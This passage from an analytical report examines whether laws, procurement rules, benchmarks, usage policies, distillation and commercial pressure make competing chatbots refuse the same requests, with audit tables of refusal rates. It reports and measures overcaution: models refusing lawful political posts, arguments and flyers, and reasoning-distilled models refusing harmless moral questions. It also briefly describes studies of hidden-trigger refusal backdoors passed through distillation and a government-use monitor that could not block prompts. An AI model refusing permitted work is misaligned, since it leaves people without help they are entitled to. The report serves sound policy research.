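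The reply is more convincing for text than for images. The AI Act doesn't ban political opinions or criticism of governments, and the one large European model in Aleph Alpha's audit, Mistral Small, gave balanced answers to most questions that are sensitive in China. Those answers don't settle the matter, because European rules give Mistral no reason to avoid those subjects. Questions about hate speech, migration and religion would be a harder test.

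No audit has measured whether the AI Act, the Code of Practice or the DSA raised any model's refusal rate. An auditor could send the same prompts from inside and outside the EU, before and after a rule takes effect, and compare the changes. If a model's refusals rose from 20% to 26% in the EU but from 20% to 21% in the United States, the extra five points would be good evidence of a European effect. But if the developer retrained one model for everyone because of the rule, refusals would rise equally in both places and the comparison would show no effect.

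Such a study of the nudification ban needs results from before 2 December 2026, preferably from before July, when companies learned the final text. Researchers who tested image generators earlier in the year could rerun their prompts. They would also need to include lawful requests that resemble prohibited ones, such as swimwear and medical images, because a test of only prohibited requests can't detect over-refusal.

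## Do US federal purchasing rules change what models refuse?

US federal purchasing rules probably affect what models refuse for government users more than what they refuse for the public. Unlike China's rules, the US rules mainly discourage refusals and one-sided answers. But developers had started making their public models answer more political questions before the first US rule appeared in July 2025, and the available tests can't separate the rules' effect from that earlier trend.

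### When a buyer can act like a regulator

A developer that dislikes the government's terms has three choices. It can give up the sale, make a separate version for the government, or change its model for everyone. Only the last choice affects what the public sees. If money were all that mattered, the developer would make the cheapest choice, as in these invented cases:

| | Business lost by rejecting the terms | Cost of a separate version | Cost of changing the model for everyone | Cheapest choice |
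|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small contract | 10 | 20 | 50 | Give up the sale |
| Large contract, cheap separate version | 100 | 20 | 50 | Make a separate version |
| Large contract, expensive separate version | 100 | 80 | 50 | Change the model for everyone |

Direct federal sales have been small for the leading developers. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That averages at most $100 million a year, or about 2.5% of the $4 billion in annualised revenue that press reports gave for the company at the time.

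Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work, since March 2025. That same year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to allow uses that suited the CDC's mission. This reduced refusals for the CDC, but nothing in the court's account suggests that it did so for the public.

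The government has more power when it can threaten a company's other business. In February 2026, it barred defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic told an appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Losing that much business would be more like losing a licence, which Chinese developers risk, than losing one customer.

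### Executive Order 14319 and the budget office's memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. One of its examples of such AI is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made images celebrating those of people of other races. The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), by Office of Management and Budget (OMB) director Vought (2025), tells agencies how to apply them.

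- *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality* means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output.

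The second principle has an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. An official can therefore ask for a speech that argues only one side of a tax debate.

Neither principle limits how often a model may refuse, but uneven refusals could violate the second. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 requests to argue for left-wing policies and 30 of 100 matching requests for right-wing ones. It is unhelpful but even-handed. A model that refuses 2 of the first group and 12 of the second is more likely to fail a neutrality test, even though it refuses far less often.

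An agency must ask every vendor for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report outputs that break the principles, and summary documents about the model, system or data. For riskier uses, it can also ask which outputs the safety filters restrict and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. An agency that asks both questions could learn that a refusal exists because of European or Chinese law.

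The memorandum applied to new purchases as soon as OMB issued it on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. They should also make compliance a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

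National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible. The requirements therefore did not cover many of the military and intelligence uses that later caused the dispute with Anthropic.

### How the Energy Department applied the principles

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the two principles into a contract clause on 8 May, about two months after the deadline. Under the clause, the model's answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

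Vendors have to test for bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible. A tester might ask a model to argue for stricter gun laws, then against them, and compare the replies. The comparison will reveal whether the model writes one essay and refuses the other, but a test that looks only for bias may find nothing wrong if the model refuses both.

Under the clause, the Energy Department makes a "reasonable" judgment about whether the vendor has materially failed to comply. The clause has no numerical pass mark like the one in China's standard, which caps refusals in a sample of 300. If the department finds a failure, the vendor gets a fixed period to correct the problem at its own expense. If the vendor doesn't correct it, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the AI's functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract.

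The clause doesn't yet cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department found it hard to decide how the policy should apply to research, and it promised further guidance.

### The draft clause that banned some refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies use, went much further in a draft published in March 2026. That draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), barred an AI system from refusing a request for data or analysis because of its vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose".

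The next sentence of the draft limited its effect by exempting vendors from having to retrain a model or change its weights. A vendor would therefore have had to remove a refusal that came from its usage policy or service filter, but could apparently have kept one that came from post-training. This division is awkward because developers often put the same policy both in post-training and in their usage rules or filters. The draft also let an agency and a vendor agree on different terms for a particular order.

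The law firm Baker Botts concluded that the draft overrode vendors' safety policies. But GSA also wanted notice within seven days of any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails. It apparently wanted to keep protections against faulty or dangerous output but stop vendors from deciding which lawful tasks the government could perform.

Here is how OMB's principles and the March draft would probably treat four replies to a request about tax policy:

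| Reply | OMB's two principles | GSA's March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the main arguments on both sides | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Takes one side without being asked | Possible breach | Possible breach |
| Refuses to discuss tax policy at all | No clear breach | Breach if a discretionary policy caused it |
| Argues for one side but refuses to argue for the other | Possible breach | Possible breach on both bias and refusal |

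Only the two-sided answer is safe under both sets of terms. If vendors responded to these terms the same way, rival models would converge on fewer refusals and more balanced answers, whereas in China refusing or repeating the official position is often the safest choice. But OMB's principles alone don't rule out a model that politely avoids every political argument.

GSA revised the draft in June after industry objected, and asked for comments before deciding whether to adopt it. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision limited the government's licence to the work in the contract and to the model's commercially available functions. It also required written notice and a chance to correct a breach before the government could end a contract for cause.

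The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a policy an agency can use before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared from the clause, along with the ban on building in partisan judgments. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

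Neither Crowell & Moring's summary of the June draft nor Will's report on the final clause mentions the sentence on refusals. The narrower licence in June suggests that GSA was retreating from that sentence. But the final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of contracts on 6 November, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

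### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted similar freedom for military users. In autumn 2025, it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement.

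In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that can shut a company out of defence contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the designation.

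The dispute concerned contract terms, not Claude's refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two bans and could not directly see how the military used its model. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Removing the bans would have changed what the military had promised not to do, without necessarily changing Claude's answers.

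Refusals became more important in the government's defence of the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Katsas later wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security tasks. On this view, a developer's ability to train a model to refuse is itself a risk for the buyer.

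Two courts have reached different results on designations made under different laws:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reasoning | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI use | Hegseth acted within his authority to judge supply risks |

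The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in the department's work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

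The episode shows how much pressure a buyer can apply, but not that the pressure makes rivals alike. Anthropic accepted a large commercial risk to keep two restrictions, while Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised its concerns. The threat also looked less like a purchasing condition once it extended to Anthropic's unrelated business with defence contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made the same distinction, accepting that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor but not that it could impose these broader penalties.

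### Have models become more even-handed?

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025, after the executive order but before OMB's memorandum. OpenAI gave its models about 500 prompts on 100 topics and scored the replies for five kinds of bias, including refusing political questions without a good reason. It reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. GPT-5 came out two weeks after the order, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on it beforehand.

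Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for help with the same subject from opposing political positions, and Claude judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and engaged. Dividing the models by release date gives a rough test of the order's effect:

| Model | Developer | Released before the July 2025 order? | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Yes | 97% |
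| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | No | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | No | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Yes | 66% |

The two highest scores for even-handedness went to models released before the order, so the order can't have caused them. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4, with the two Claude models at 3% and 5%. Five of the six models were already fairly similar before OMB told agencies what to put in contracts. Anthropic chose the questions, defined even-handedness and used its own model to grade the answers, so small differences between Claude and the other models mean little.

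Other changes came before the federal purchasing rules. Anthropic had been training Claude to discuss politics even-handedly since early 2024. OpenAI revised its published guidelines in February 2025 to encourage answers that present several perspectives on controversial subjects. In April 2025, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of its test questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta's figure for Llama 4 is much lower than Anthropic's, which shows how much a refusal rate depends on the questions.

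These dates don't rule out political influence. Trump had already signed another order in January 2025 that called for AI free from "ideological bias". Developers that hoped for federal contracts, or feared conflict with the new administration, could have changed their models before any purchasing rule required it. They also had commercial reasons to reduce refusals that annoyed users.

Independent audits show little sign that refusal rates have converged among the leading federal vendors. In April 2025, the SpeechMap project found that OpenAI's models had become more reluctant to answer political prompts over time, although GPT-4.1 had slightly reversed the trend. xAI's Grok 3 answered 96% of the prompts, compared with an average of 71% across all models tested. A year later, the updated audit by Waight and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still refused political questions unusually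 often. The two sets of results don't form a single trend, because SpeechMap asked for help with controversial arguments while Waight and colleagues asked about countries and their leaders.

Both audits tested the versions sold to ordinary customers, while the purchasing rules cover the versions that agencies buy. A developer could have removed many refusals for federal users without changing either audit's results. Under the March draft of the GSA clause, the government could test a vendor's model with its own questions without having to disclose the questions or methods. The government could therefore hold the best evidence of the rules' effect without publishing it.

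### Objections and the government's reply

Many objections concern vague language. Neither OMB's memorandum nor the March draft defines an "ideological dogma", and the draft's only example was diversity, equity and inclusion. A vendor could reasonably have concluded that officials would look harder for left-wing than right-wing bias. GSA removed the example in June, but *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the revised clause, which included the "unbiased AI principles".

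Neutrality is also hard to measure because people disagree about where the centre is. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. These results support the government's claim that there is a problem, but they also show that the size of any violation depends on who judges it.

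The two principles can also conflict. If someone asks whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, the truthful answer is no. But that answer disadvantages a viewpoint many people hold, and the Energy Department's clause forbids models from doing that by default. A vendor worried about violating the clause might train its model to present the question as an open dispute, which would make its answers less accurate, or to avoid the question, which would increase refusals.

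Critics also fear that officials will use contracts to control what companies let their models say to everyone. The US Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding conditions to regulate speech outside the programme it pays for. Under that rule, a requirement for a federal chatbot is much easier to defend than a demand that a company retrain its public model. But if a developer can afford to make only one model, a condition on federal sales can also affect what that model says to the public.

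The government replies that it is acting as a customer. Executive Order 14319 says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideology. Vought's memorandum also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. In the Anthropic case, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

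That reply is strong where an agency chooses a model that performs its lawful tasks. It is weaker where officials punish a company's other business, or judge political balance with tests that the company can't see. GSA's later revisions answer some of the objections, but they also make the clause less likely to change what rival models refuse, because a vendor that need only make "reasonable efforts" has less reason to change its model.

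## What makes developers refuse alike where no state requires it?

Competing developers agree on many refusals that no government ordered, mostly of requests involving violence, weapons and similar dangers. They agree much less on contested political speech, where even American rivals under the same law differ widely. A rule explains only the agreement that would disappear if the government repealed it. In the *FalseReject* comparison, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models shared about 56% of their combined refusals without a common licence. If two Chinese models shared 60% on the same prompts, licensing might explain only about four percentage points of that overlap.

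American developers have to obey criminal law and can be sued, but no regulator decides which political answers a public chatbot may give. This makes them a useful comparison group.

### How much do rivals agree on lawful speech?

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, sent 64 prompts to eight models in August and September 2025. All the prompts were lawful but contested, on subjects such as transgender athletes and blame for the war in Ukraine. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments behind a position and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

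| Developer | Arguments refused (of 24) | Posts refused (of 40) | Refusal rate, 2025 | Refusal rate, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0% | |
| Meta | 0 | 3 | 5% | |
| Mistral | 0 | 3 | 5% | |
| Google | 0 | 6 | 9% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 0 | 13 | 20% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 8 | 20% | |
| Anthropic | 0 | 17 | 27% | 64% |
| Alibaba | 6 | 24 | 47% | |

The five American developers' refusal rates ranged from 0 to 27%. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models each refused 13 prompts, but not all the same ones. All of the OpenAI model's refusals were for posts, compared with eight of the DeepSeek model's. The two could therefore have at most eight refusals in common, out of 18 prompts refused by at least one of them, an overlap of 0.44.

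The three developers with results from both years became more alike by refusing less. The gap between their highest and lowest refusal rates fell from 35 percentage points in 2024 to 18 in 2025. The think tank added prompts between the two tests, so some of the change may come from the different questions. It also ran each prompt only once, in English, and its count of refusals included replies that contradicted the request.

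Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, also found two models that avoided requests equally often but differed in what they avoided. They turned news headlines into opinion questions and asked models for social media posts on both sides. No model openly refused, but OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek each deflected 22% of requests for a post answering "no" by writing one answering "yes". GPT tended to avoid posts against free speech principles, while DeepSeek avoided posts that accused China of destabilising the Middle East.

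*DeflectBench* (2026) provides the most direct measure of whether models refuse the same requests. It asked four models to produce rhetorical fallacies about various claims, using several styles of request, and compared how often they refused each combination of claim and style. The correlation between Claude's and GPT's refusal rates was 0.68, so either model's rates account for about 46% of the variation in the other's (0.68²). No other pair's correlation exceeded 0.13, but those low figures are weak evidence that the models refuse different things, because the other two models almost never refused and their rates hardly varied.

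The reaction Claude and GPT shared was mainly to how the user framed the request, and much less to the claim itself. The 2025 results in the table look similar. Models from five developers outside China refused 42 prompts in total, all of them requests for a post. These models would explain a controversial position but sometimes wouldn't promote it.

### Shared hazard lists and usage policies

Developers refuse alike partly because they test their models against the same lists of hazards. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 categories of hazard in three classes: physical harm; psychological, social or economic damage; and hazards that depend on the situation. A developer that wants a good score has a reason to train its model on the same categories as its rivals. China's list of 31 risks creates a similar incentive, but a developer that scores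 poorly on AILuminate loses some reputation, not its right to operate.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* found that all the models it tested refused more often on certain high-risk topics. But OpenAI's models gave more curt refusals on chemical risks, while Claude Opus 4 refused far more biology questions because Anthropic had added a special filter. It is unclear whether benchmarks caused the common pattern, since they may just record dangers that most developers already took seriously.

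Usage policies, the contracts that tell customers what they may not do with a model, work in a similar way. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. These are some of the most and least common:

| Explicitly banned use | Policies (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Disinformation or misinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
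| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |

Developers hold users to a usage policy and also build it into the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice, and Anthropic tested whether Claude mistook harmless prompts for policy breaches. Developers of open-weight models often reuse one another's licences. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried Meta's Llama 2 licence, which includes a list of banned uses.

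Developers with similar policies can still refuse at very different rates. In 2025, seven of the eight companies in the Future of Free Speech audit had rules against hate speech and disinformation. The exception was xAI, whose model refused nothing. This is some evidence that policies influence refusals, but the other seven companies' refusal rates ranged from 5% to 47%. Most of the rules were vague. DeepSeek, for example, banned "offensive" and "vulgar" content without defining either term, and only Mistral listed which groups its hate-speech rule protected.

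### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also pick up a competitor's habits through distillation, which means training on answers from the competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million prompts through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. When several US agencies made similar accusations in early September, China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later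 that month. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of any Chinese model comes from distillation, and the public accusations don't measure it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out.

Experiments suggest that distillation passes on a general attitude to risk more reliably than particular refusals. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a teacher model to accept a risk of harm to people when that served a business goal, and another version to avoid it. Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and smaller models learned from the correct answers, which contained no refusals and nothing about safety.

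One of these students avoided the harmful choice in 59% of test scenarios when it learned from the cautious teacher, and in 31% when it learned from the other. But the choice of teacher made no consistent difference on two standard tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teacher models trained to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Student models that learned only from the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour. Distillation can also change refusals unintentionally. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-trained models.

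In Liu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models refused requests about Chinese politics far more often than American models did. If the two developers did train on Claude's answers, doing so had little effect on political refusals, or later training masked that effect.

In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models, and by August 2026 Anthropic had not accused the company of doing so (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If distillation spreads refusals, those of ByteDance's Doubao should resemble Claude's less than Kimi's do, at least on subjects Chinese rules don't cover.

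### Common data and similar prose

Developers also train on much of the same web text, which includes accounts of laws and taboos and now many replies from earlier chatbots, including refusals. The *Cross-National Audit* of 37 countries suggested that shared text affects how favourable political answers are. It probably does, but the case is weaker for refusals. Greene and Shapiro argue that large commercial models probably don't differ much in their training data, so the differences between them must come mainly from the companies' design choices.

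Models from different developers give similar answers to open-ended requests, which seems at first to support the data explanation. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical ones score 1. Answers from different developers' models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both opened a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output could be the cause, but they did not test either.

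This work is evidence about style and content but hardly any about refusals, because the researchers deliberately chose harmless requests, such as mottos and metaphors, that a model has little reason to refuse. Two models can write nearly the same advertisement and still disagree about which political posts to write, as DeepSeek and GPT did in the studies above, although the model versions differed.

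Even the similarity of style may be smaller than it looks. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of the original study's range may reflect little more than a shared topic. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether this extra similarity is real, partly because neither study compared the models with people answering the same prompts.

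The wording of refusals has become more varied. Li and colleagues found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical, and that Llama 3.1 had its own stock sentence. Refusals from newer models more often include an explanation, worded differently each time.

### Lawsuits, bad press and customers

Lawsuits and scandals punish harmful answers much more than unnecessary refusals, so they create the same one-sided incentive as China's penalties.

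In the United States, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and similar cases against the companion chatbot Character.AI raise the question of whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, according to the free-speech organisation FIRE. If courts decide it doesn't, developers will lose a constitutional defence and may become more careful. But fear of lawsuits doesn't explain much of the present pattern of refusals on political subjects, because the five American developers face the same courts, yet one refused none of the prompts and another refused more than a quarter.

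Fear of bad press fits the evidence better. The Future of Free Speech names reputational risk as one reason companies restrict more than the law demands. A Facebook post written by a chatbot can circulate without the conversation that produced it, and an embarrassing post is more likely to become a news story than a summary of other people's arguments. This would explain why the developers outside China refused only posts, though a policy against disinformation campaigns would too.

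Customers' demands are the hardest cause to observe. A bank doesn't need political opinions from its website's chatbot and could be harmed by an offensive reply, so a developer with many such customers may prefer a cautious model. Klyman notes that contracts with cloud companies and other distributors often restrict use, but these contracts are mostly private. Customers can also ask for fewer refusals, as the CDC did with Claude.

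Regular monitoring could help separate these motives. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues, starting with OpenAI's moderation tool and models including GPT-4.1. If several developers' models began refusing the same subject within weeks of a lawsuit or scandal, the timing would be better evidence of their developers' motives than a single audit can provide.

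### Competition for fewer refusals

Some developers now compete to refuse less. SpeechMap ranks developers by how often their models help with controversial speech. In one update, Mistral 3 Large scored 98.1% and Grok 4 scored 98%, while OpenAI ranked 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19.

Bad publicity can push a developer towards fewer refusals as well as more. The ranking has already led xAI to change one product. After Grok 4 Fast scored only about 78%, xAI rewrote the system prompt and someone at the company asked for a new test. The reasoning version rose from 77.5% to 94.1% and the other version from 77.9% to 97.9%. A few lines of instructions thus removed between three quarters and nine tenths of the shortfall, and SpeechMap mentions no retraining.

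More cautious companies also advertise fewer refusals. Google reported work to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which aim to give a safe partial answer where an older model would have refused. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 more often answered ambiguous requests with general information instead of declining them. Federal pressure against one-sided refusals also encourages companies to refuse less, so the change can't be attributed to competition alone.

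Competition doesn't have to make rival models refuse the same requests, though. Users who dislike refusals can choose Grok or Mistral, and businesses that fear embarrassment can choose a stricter model. As long as both groups pay, developers have a commercial reason to keep their refusal policies different.

### Where does agreement stop at a border?

If a national rule causes a refusal, developers under that rule should share it and developers elsewhere should not. If the cause is a common hazard list or fear of scandal, developers in different countries should refuse alike. The Oversight Board's audit of March 2026 is a fairly good test of these explanations. The Board sent ten models the same requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities and five that don't. The requests were in English, with the hosting companies' filters off, and came from Australia, so none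 of the ten countries' speech laws applied to the user.

The models refused requests to justify or celebrate violence against a government at nearly the same rate for the restrictive countries (92%) as for the others (94%). Both DeepSeek models and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused over 97% of these requests. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused the least often, but still more than 70% of the time.

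Refusals to give yes-or-no opinions on leaders and governments showed no national pattern, and the overall refusal rate was 41% for both groups of countries. DeepSeek, Grok and Llama almost never refused, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash often did. Each developer seems to decide for itself whether its models refuse these questions.

Flyers and poems criticising the authorities are the most revealing case. Refusals rose from 1% to 30% in Gemini 3 Pro when the request concerned a restrictive country, from 0 to 30% in Llama 4 and from 4% to 30% in DeepSeek-R1. The Board also reported how often three American models refused a protest flyer about a named leader, in five attempts each:

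| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| King of Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Crown prince of Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| President of Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| President of Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Prime minister of Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| President of Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among these nine leaders, Gemini usually refused requests about every leader for whom Llama usually refused, and Claude usually did so for every leader for whom Gemini did. The three companies share no licence or regulator that would ask for this. They may all be trying to protect protesters, or their models may have trained on the same text and learned from it which governments punish criticism. Neither explanation makes refusal inevitable, since Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers or poems.

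Adding the Future of Free Speech results and Liu and colleagues' experiment gives this picture:

| Request | Models from China | Models from elsewhere | Does agreement stop at China's border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify or celebrate violence against a government | Over 97% refused | 72% to over 97% refused | No |
| Give a yes-or-no political opinion | Almost never refused | From almost never to often | There is little agreement to begin with |
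| Write a flyer or poem against a restrictive government | 30% and 35% refused | From 0 to at least 59% refused | No |
| Set out arguments on a contested subject | 21% and 25% refused, all on topics sensitive in China | None refused | Yes |
| Write a statement about Chinese policy | At least 72% refused | At most 1.4% refused | Yes |

Only the last two rows show the pattern that a legal cause would produce, and both concern plain discussion of subjects that Beijing controls. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would see it refuse 30% or more of the requests for flyers criticising authoritarian governments, and might mistakenly blame Chinese law. But Llama refused the same share, and Meta would have no new reason to change it if China repealed its rules.

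## Does regulation bring models together across countries or pull them apart?

A strict rule in one country can change what a chatbot refuses everywhere, but developers can easily confine the change to that country. Models from China, Russia, the Gulf and the West also evaluate political figures differently, although competing models from the same country often differ too. So far, the evidence points more towards national differences than towards one worldwide refusal policy.

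### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a country bans chatbots from discussing a separatist party. Developers might refuse questions about the party everywhere, which would spread one strict policy across the world. Or the country's own developers might refuse while foreign developers that don't sell there keep answering, which would divide models into national groups. An international developer might also keep one model but block the questions only for users in that country, or its model might refuse them only in the local language.

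An auditor could tell these outcomes apart by asking models from several countries the same questions and varying the user's location and language separately. A model might apply one set of restrictions to an English speaker in Abu Dhabi because of location and another to an Arabic speaker in Chicago because of language.

| Outcome | Same service, new location | Same service, new language | Developers from different countries |
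|---|---|---|---|
| One strict policy spreads | Same refusals | Same refusals | Become more alike after the strict rule takes effect |
| National groups | Same refusals | Same refusals | Resemble their compatriots more than their foreign rivals |
| One model, several behaviours | Refusals may change | Refusals may change | Resemble each other when they serve the same country or language |

Whether models refuse the same things across countries can depend on the subject. Most large developers block child sexual abuse images everywhere. But models from China refuse statements about Chinese policy far more often than American models do, and X stopped Grok from making bikini pictures of real people only where such pictures are illegal.

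Audits usually vary the language of the prompts but send them all from one place, such as Belgium or Australia, so they provide much better evidence about the effects of language than about those of location.

### The Brussels effect

The "Brussels effect" is the way European rules change products and laws far outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised the term in a 2012 article and a later book. A company that redesigns a product for the EU may find it cheaper to sell the new version everywhere than to maintain two versions. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which changed products in several countries that had not adopted it.

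Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the draft AI Act. They distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies follow European rules elsewhere by choice, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the rules. A de facto effect occurs only if a European rule is stricter than those elsewhere and a company stays in the EU market despite it and decides to sell the compliant version abroad.

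That is more likely when the market is large and served by multinational companies, the rule is stringent, and the regulator can write and enforce it well. It is also more likely when few customers would leave if the product became more expensive or less useful, and when separate versions are expensive to make.

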